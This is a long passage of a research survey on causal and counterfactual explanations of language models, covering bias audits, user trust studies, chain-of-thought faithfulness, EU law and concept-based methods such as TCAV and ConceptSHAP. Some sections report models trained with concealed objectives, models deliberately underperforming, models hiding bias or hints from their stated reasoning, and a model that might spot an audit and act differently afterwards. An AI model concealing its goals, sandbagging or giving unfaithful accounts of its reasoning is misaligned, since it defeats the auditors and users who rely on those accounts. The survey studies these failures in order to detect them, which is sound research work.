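Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied people who didn't know what the fault was. They edited images to include a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that gave away the correct answer. They then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

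Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty models a median rating of 4. Without a warning about possible faults, the median was 3 for each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made participants more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell below 3 only for participants who used TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user names.

Explanations could also raise false alarms. Heat maps, which mark the important parts of an image, often highlighted the hospital tag even for models that did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues identified these models with a counterfactual test, in which they added the tag to images without it and counted how often the prediction changed to the class that the tag indicated. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent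 of the time. The test gave a clear answer where the heat maps did not, but the researchers could run it only because they knew about the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the negative result. It proposed another way to compare explanation methods and concluded that some may detect unknown faults.

### Hidden behaviours in chat models

More recent experiments plant whole patterns of behaviour in chat models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they used an exploitable reward model, a program that scores answers during training and has flaws the trained model can take advantage of. They also trained the model to conceal the objective. The teams investigated with various auditing tools.

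*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the concealed objective. This shows that people can uncover such an objective, but four teams are too few to separate the value of the tools from the skill of the people using them. The teams also can't repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer. In another auditing game (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

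Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. One made the model defer to users who were wrong, and another made it favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour, and then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from disclosing the behaviour, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, so the success rates are more generous than they would be for a single guess.

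With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by using a second model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

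The agent often failed to identify a behaviour even when it had evidence of it. In one case, an internal tool found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a more successful case, the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but when a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

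The invented users suggested a concept to test, and the comparison tested it. A counterfactual explanation can test a concept, but it needs something else to suggest one. The results may also be optimistic because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

### Counterfactual audits in hiring and medicine

Bias audits don't have to search for concepts to test, because race and gender are obvious choices. The usual design comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with White-sounding names received more replies than those with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such studies the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is part of the design.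 In one respect, the design suits language models even better than employers, because a model can process the second version with no memory of the first.

An audit that changes names to test for racial bias may not isolate the effect of race, because a name can also suggest social class or age. The audit measures the combined effect of the name and everything it suggests.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied this design to 14 models released over three years. It tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applications for race, and 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs each for gender. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female names.

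Other audits have found different patterns. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, itself an audit of six model families, summarises several of them. In one, models across 42 prompt templates gave worse advice about people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst advice about Black women. In another, with more than 750,000 prompts, recommendations on hiring and salaries favoured names that sounded White and female.

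The wording of the task may explain some of the disagreement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job advertisements. Some models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some disadvantaged non-White candidates when it used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that averaged over both kinds of advertisement might find no gap, even though race affected the decisions in each.

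How an audit collects its answers also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name, and announced their planned comparisons in advance. None of the 36 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about two would be expected to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names. The models may still have been biased, because the effect could have been too small to detect. But an audit that uses only ratings may be of little use for judging a system that ranks.

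### Sensitivity in an artificial world

Toker and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties because they knew the true effects in their artificial world. To measure how much a model's predictions changed when a concept changed, they added up the absolute changes in the three label probabilities for each pair of texts. The sum ranges from 0, for no change, to 2, for a complete switch from one label to another.

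They compared DeBERTa, a small model trained on CVs from the artificial world, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained on them. The last column gives the corresponding effect on the true label.

| Concept changed in the CV | GPT-4o | DeBERTa | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.417 | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Gender | 0.208 | 0.432 | 0.369 |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.613 | 0.913 |
| Education | 0.679 | 1.297 | 1.357 |
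| Certificates | 0.227 | 0.732 | 0.599 |
| Work experience | 0.727 | 0.285 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o responded much less to race, gender and age than DeBERTa did. Toker and colleagues suspect that post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour, caused the difference, but they did not test this. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

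Their other results give reasons for doubt. GPT-4o was also only about half as sensitive as DeBERTa to education, and less than a third as sensitive to certificates, which no developer would want a hiring model to ignore. DeBERTa had learned from labels that depended on race and gender, so its training rewarded high sensitivity to them. And in the data set on violence against nurses, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.724, about twice DeBERTa's 0.350, while the true effect was 0.484.

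The figures also don't measure discrimination as most people understand it. Because the sums use absolute changes, they don't show which group a model favoured. The prompt for GPT-4o included an instruction to use demographic information, which a real employer would presumably leave out. The figures for gender measure its total effect, so a model that ignored gender but responded to education could still have a gender sensitivity above zero.

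### Is behavioural testing enough?

A sceptic might say that all this is just testing. A counterfactual audit is a behavioural test, since it involves comparing a model's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside the model. The check that Adebayo and colleagues made by adding the hospital tag is also a behavioural test. The most successful tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments also worked through inputs and outputs.

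The sceptic is right that these causal questions don't require access to a model's internals, but an ordinary behavioural test may not answer them. In the urgent-messages example, a developer who treated scores above 0.5 as urgent would classify 90 per cent of both severe and mild cases correctly at the first hospital. The fault appears only when someone changes the symptoms and keeps the telltale line, or changes the line and keeps the symptoms. Testers can use causal reasoning to decide which texts to compare and what to hold fixed.

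A serious weakness of behavioural tests is that they cover only the inputs someone has tried. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says developers can discover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying things out. He hopes that looking inside models will eventually let developers block jailbreaks systematically. He also argues that AI's opacity keeps it out of many financial and safety-critical uses, where even a few mistakes could do great harm.

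The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in the first place, rather than explanations of opaque ones. If a screening model adds points for experience and education, for example, anyone can read the effect of each from the formula, without counterfactual texts.

That is a good solution when the inputs are already a short list of facts. With text, the facts have to be extracted first, usually by a language model. If that model rates the same career as less impressive when the applicant is a woman, the formula will look fair but the scores will still be biased. A counterfactual audit of the whole system would detect this bias, so it remains useful even when the final step is easy to read.

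Another doubt is how far a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can rely on any explanation. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research in interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) or any other approach will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. But Nanda is no more confident in methods that use only outputs, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He recommends using both kinds of method as layers in a wider defence.

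His argument is about superintelligent systems that might deceive people, which is a much harder problem than whether a hiring model responds to names, but part of it also applies to hiring models. A counterfactual audit can support a claim that changing the name moves the score by less than a stated amount for certain jobs, names and prompts, but not that the model has no hidden bias. If a model could recognise an audit, it might treat the two versions of an application alike during the test and differently afterwards.

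Internal methods could in principle expose such a model, but researchers would have to persuade people who can't check the methods. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda favoured testing internal methods on measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals. Finding planted faults is one such task, because the researchers know the right answer.

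## Do explanations give people good reason to trust a system?

Most people who read an explanation of a model's decision can't check it. A rejected applicant or a busy doctor can only judge whether the explanation sounds right before deciding how much to rely on the model. A convincing explanation can therefore raise trust in a bad model as easily as in a good one, and whether that trust is useful depends on what caused it.

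### Warranted and unwarranted trust

People trust a model to do something in particular, such as to be accurate or not to discriminate by race. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls what the model is trusted to do a contract. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it is trustworthy and accept the risk of being wrong. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore doesn't measure trust, because they risk nothing by being wrong.

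Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if someone broke the model, so that trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate. To test for warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The amount of change shows how much of the trust is warranted.

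Trust in a model can be warranted by a good record in realistic tests. It can also be warranted by the model's reasoning, if the user understands how the model actually reaches its decisions and considers that reasoning good. An unfaithful explanation can't give the user this understanding. If an explanation doesn't depend on how the model decides, it will stay just as convincing when the model starts deciding badly. Trust based on that explanation won't fall when it should, so it is unwarranted by definition.

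A hypothetical example shows the harm this does. A loan officer judges 75 per cent of applications correctly on her own. She follows 70 per cent of a model's recommendations and decides the other cases herself, but she cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. When the model starts adding a fluent rationale that sounds equally good whether the recommendation is right or wrong, she follows 90 per cent. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

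| Accuracy of the model | She follows 70 per cent | She follows 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| 50 per cent | 57.5 | 52.5 |

A model's rationale helps a user a little if the model is more accurate than she is, but does more harm than that if the model is less accurate. She can't tell from the rationale which is the case, so if an update lowered the model's accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent, she would keep relying on it as before.

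A faithful explanation would give her a chance to notice, but she would also need to understand it and know enough about lending to recognise bad reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about decision trees, which are simple enough to read in full. A layperson who reads one for a task that needs expert knowledge still has no basis for trusting it.

### What people do with explanations

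Early user studies were discouraging. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five explanation methods help people predict a model's output on new inputs, using text and tabular data. It found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input did. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so high user ratings are weak evidence that a method works.

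Predicting a model is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the system alone outperformed both the person and the team, in which case the team would do best to let the system decide. They therefore used a system about as accurate as their participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Working with the system improved people's decisions on the three data sets, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

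*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Chaleshtori et al., 2024) found that only 4 of more than 50 data sets used in explanation research were suitable for studying real decisions. In the paper's own study, people checked legal claims against contracts. The model's predictions, with or without explanations, didn't help them work faster while maintaining quality.

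The most detailed recent experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gave 308 participants eight factual questions each, with chatbot-style answers from an invented model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanations were therefore arguments for an answer and gave participants no information about how a model had arrived at it.

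The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta (in per cent) and how good they thought its justification was (from 1 to 7).

| What came with the answer | Agreed, answer correct | Agreed, answer wrong | Justification, answer correct | Justification, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
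| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The most informative result is that participants who saw only an explanation rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for correct ones.

The experiment comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because it varied whether Theta's answers were correct. Warranted trust should fall when the answer is wrong. With explanations alone, agreement was 4.6 points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, but with sources alone it was 5.2 points lower. Participants clicked on a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases when sources were available, so a minority who checked may account for much of the difference.

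On these figures, participants would do better with explanations than without for any system that is right more than about 30 per cent of the time, as most are, because explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by only 4.6. But people would gain in the same way if they simply deferred to the system more often, as the loan officer did, and the ratings suggest that this is what happened. Participants with explanations were more confident, and only 28 per cent of them wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw a correct answer on its own.

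Participants did rely less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on other wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. In one of Theta's explanations, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Three explanations are a small sample, and a contradiction in a long technical answer would be harder to spot.

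### Do causal explanations do any better?

None of these experiments compared causal explanations with non-causal ones. Two others come closer, but both used systems that take a short list of facts as input rather than text.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested whether explanations help people understand a model and trust it in practice. Participants saw no explanation, feature importance scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual gives a single alternative value that would change the prediction, such as an income of 40,000 euros, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of such values. Only interval counterfactuals did significantly better than no explanation.

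This is weak support for causal explanations. Point counterfactuals are just as causal and brought no significant improvement, so the benefit may come from the extra information in a range. Each method was also compared with no explanation, so a significant improvement from ranges but not from point counterfactuals does not establish that ranges are better.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) compared two kinds of explanation that this report counts as causal, statements of a decision's cause and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision. The 127 participants predicted a simple system's decisions more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with none, but no more accurately than with statements of the cause. They still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. People have no obvious reason to trust one explanation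 more than another if it doesn't help them understand the system any better.

The claim that only causal explanations can justify trust in a language model therefore rests on the argument from definitions, and user studies have not yet confirmed it. To test it properly, researchers would show some people the measured effects of concepts on a model's output and show others an equally polished explanation based on correlations, then damage the model and check which group's trust fell.

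### When a model explains itself

The explanations people now see most often are the model's own. Chatbots usually justify their answers without being asked. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Such text is easy to read and takes almost no extra effort to get. But the model learned to write plausible text, so its explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

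In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) devised an early test of whether a model's explanations reflect what changed its predictions. They inserted words into a text until the model's prediction changed, then looked for those words in its explanation of the new prediction. In one example, the model judged that a description of a man in a black suit neither supported nor contradicted the statement "A tall person in a suit." After they inserted "blue" before "suit" in the statement, the model changed its judgement to a contradiction. Its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention the colour.

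Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to versions of T5, a Google model that is small by today's standards, on three data sets. In the configuration with the most failures on each data set, they found an insertion that exposed a failure for 37, 52 and 59 per cent of the texts. They point out that these figures do not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. The search may miss insertions that would expose a failure, and a model can pass by mentioning the inserted word while leaving out something else that influenced its prediction. An inserted word may also change the prediction indirectly, by altering how other words affect the model.

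In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by including a suggested answer, and found that models shifted towards the answer the bias favoured without mentioning the bias in their chains of thought. They also gave models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, and added weak evidence that the models could use to justify a stereotyped answer.

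Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender, so an employer who read only the explanations would have no reason to suspect gender bias.

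### Comparing what models cite with what affects them

Both of the 2023 tests look for particular failures. Matton and colleagues wanted a general measure, and built one that compares how often a model cites each concept with how much that concept affects its answers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and other values they could have.
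2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest the same.
3. The explained model answers the original question and each rewritten one 50 times.
4. A statistical model estimates how far each change shifts the answers. It pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts each one presents as an influence.

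The size of a shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P(y) is the probability of answer y before the change and P′(y) the probability after it, the divergence is

D = Σ P′(y) · log(P′(y) / P(y))

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. It is zero if the answers don't shift at all. With natural logarithms, a shift from an even split between two answers to a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.37. The effect of a concept is the average divergence over its alternative values.

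The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the rates of mention. A score of 1 means that the rate of mention rises in exact proportion to the effect. A score of 0 means there is no such relationship, and a negative score means that the model tends to cite the concepts that matter least. The table gives the average score and 90 per cent credible interval for each of two sets, 30 ambiguous questions from the social bias test and 30 questions about patients from medical licensing exams.

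| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The explanations contain real information about what influenced the answers but leave out a good deal. The intervals overlap too much to show which model is most faithful, and the scores mix very different kinds of omission.

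One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. None of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but all of them mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model refuse when a question mentions social groups. GPT-3.5's explanations hid this kind of caution less often but hid actual bias more often, which is arguably worse, even though GPT-3.5 had the highest average score.

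A medical question shows how such omissions could mislead a doctor. The patient was a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who used these explanations to check the model's reasoning would have focused on her vital signs and missed the influence of her mental state.

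One weakness of the method is that it relies on GPT-4o to change one concept and nothing else. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the records of breast cancer patients and got combinations of facts that made no medical sense. Another weakness is that the score ignores whether a concept helped or hurt. An explanation that cites a candidate's age as an advantage counts as faithful on that point even if age counted against the candidate.

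### Do reasoning models admit to using hints?

Reasoning models produce much more text before they answer, so their explanations might be more faithful. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. Adding the hint is an intervention, so if the answer changes to match it, the hint very probably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites an influential 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and information that the model was not supposed to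 have. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 per cent of the runs with a hint.

In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged suggestions from the user 53.9 per cent of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 per cent of the time. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

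By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought contained acknowledgements of the hint, compared with only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint, and many products show users only that answer or a summary.

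The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

Planted hints are also artificial, and a model that leaves them out of its explanation might still be faithful otherwise. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary test questions with no hints. One sign of unfaithfulness was that a model gave the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, with different reasoning each time. For example, if a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, it can't have reached both answers from the facts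 alone. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Baker and colleagues argue that even an unfaithful chain of thought may remain very informative for anyone monitoring a model for misbehaviour. If a model writes out a plan to cheat on a test, a monitor can step in, whatever else the text omits. Chains of thought are therefore still worth reading, but one that shows no misbehaviour is not evidence that the model behaved well.

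### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

Mayne and colleagues think that tests with hints are becoming obsolete because hints mislead capable models less and less. They propose a more positive standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They took facts about real cases, such as patients with suspected heart disease, and turned each case into a question with two possible answers. A model answered and explained its answer. An observer then predicted how the model would answer for another real case that differed in at most two facts, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

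gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

All 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, gave explanations that helped, with gains ranging from 11 to 36.5 per cent. The gains were largest for questions about diabetes, at 42.8 per cent on average, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

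To test whether models know why they act as they do, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation was consistently more useful, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitute provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. Most of the benefit apparently comes from information about how capable models tend to judge such cases. That information would be least reliable when a model used an unusual criterion, which is when people most need an explanation.

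Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 volunteers as well as language models. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that make people much more confident but hardly more accurate are a poor basis for trust, though some of the increase in confidence may be due to practice, since the explanations came in the second round.

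The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. A persuasive detail could also mislead people. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would also call police work dangerous.

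Language models that did the same task gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. On questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Results from models acting as observers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence of how much people would benefit.

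### What the law asks for

European law gives people a right to some explanations, so courts have to decide what counts as one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's data protection law entitles people in this position to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company that made the assessment must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

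The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation of the individual case, though the ruling does not explicitly require a causal explanation. The reference to principles *actually* applied also seems to require that the explanation be faithful. A rationale that a language model wrote to justify its score would therefore be hard to defend unless someone had checked it against the model's behaviour.

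Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is looser. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An employer could arguably comply by explaining that a model ranked the applicants, that a recruiter read the top twenty applications, and that experience and qualifications were decisive. The wording doesn't require the employer to find out whether a woman would have been ranked differently if she had been a man.

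Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear whether this also delays Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties but applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Until the classification rules apply, a rejected applicant may find the older data protection right easier to use, at least where the decision was fully automated.

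## Why do many causal methods explain only one model at a time?

To tell a rejected customer how a different text would have changed a decision, someone normally has to write that counterfactual text. Text generators struggled with this in 2020, so *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) instead changed the numbers that the model computes from the original text. Several other methods also work on these numbers and can explain a prediction without a counterfactual text. But the numbers are internal to one model, so the results apply only to that model.

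These models make a prediction in two steps. Most of the network turns the text x into a list of numbers, the internal representation φ(x). A small final part, the head N, turns those numbers into a probability for each star rating, so f(x) = N(φ(x)).

### TCAV

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which applied it to image classifiers. The analyst can choose a concept after the model's training is over, simply by collecting examples. For the concept of service, the procedure is:

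1. Run reviews that mention the service and reviews that don't through the model, and record their representations.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its coefficients form a direction, v.
3. For the review in question, compute the gradient of the output, which is how fast the probability of a rating would rise if each number in the representation rose slightly.
4. Multiply the gradient by the direction, number by number, and add up the products.

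For rating k, the result is

TCAV(x) = ∇N_k(φ(x)) · v

Suppose the representation had only two numbers, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). The score would be 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14, so a small step towards "mentions the service" would make the rating more likely. The original method reports the share of inputs with a positive score. Abraham and colleagues used the score itself because they wanted the size of the effect for each review.

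Replacing a rude waiter with a friendly one is a much larger change than the tiny step a gradient describes. The direction also runs from reviews that don't mention the service to reviews that do, so the score is the same for a change from rude to friendly as for a change from rude to unmentioned.

A direction that separates two groups well may also be a poor direction for changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They added directions to the model's internal numbers, a method called steering, and compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The direction that best separated true answers from false ones shifted the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference between the two groups' average representations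 did. For positive and negative sentiment, the best separator did about as well as the difference in averages. They computed their directions from a formula, whereas TCAV trains a classifier, so TCAV's directions may do better or worse.

### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, started from a different question, which was whether a list of concepts contains enough information to account for a model's predictions. They called this completeness. Their method, ConceptSHAP, then divides the credit among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. Each concept gets the average of what it adds to every possible set of the others:

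ConceptSHAP(C) = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {C}) − η(S)]

Here m is the number of concepts, S runs over all sets of concepts that leave out C, and η(S) measures how accurate the predictions remain when only the concepts in S are available. To find η(S), the analyst keeps only the representation's position along each concept direction in S. A small extra network then turns these positions into an input the head can process.

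Yeh and colleagues also used the method to discover the concepts automatically. Abraham and colleagues instead used directions from labelled reviews. They replaced accuracy with the probability of each rating to get a result for a single review. Food, service, ambiance and noise together preserved more than 90 per cent of the models' accuracy above chance, so this list of concepts was nearly complete.

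However, a complete list doesn't guarantee a correct division of credit. Suppose a model rates a restaurant as good exactly when the food is good, and is always right. Half the reviews praise the service. The food is good in 80 per cent of those and in 20 per cent of the rest. Without any concept, the predictions are right half the time. With service alone they are right 80 per cent of the time, and with food, or with both, they are always right. The shares are:

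- food: ½ (1.0 − 0.5) + ½ (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.35
- service: ½ (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.15

The model ignores service, but service still gets 30 per cent of the credit because good service helps predict good food. The Shapley values divide the information correctly, but a causal explanation should give service no credit.

### Concept erasure

Erasure methods remove a concept from the representation and check how the prediction changes, as Elazar and colleagues did with parts of speech in BERT. Their procedure comes from *Null It Out* (2020) and is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a concept with two values and a linear classifier with coefficients w, each round removes from every representation r the part that lies along w:

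r′ = r − [(w · r) / (w · w)] w

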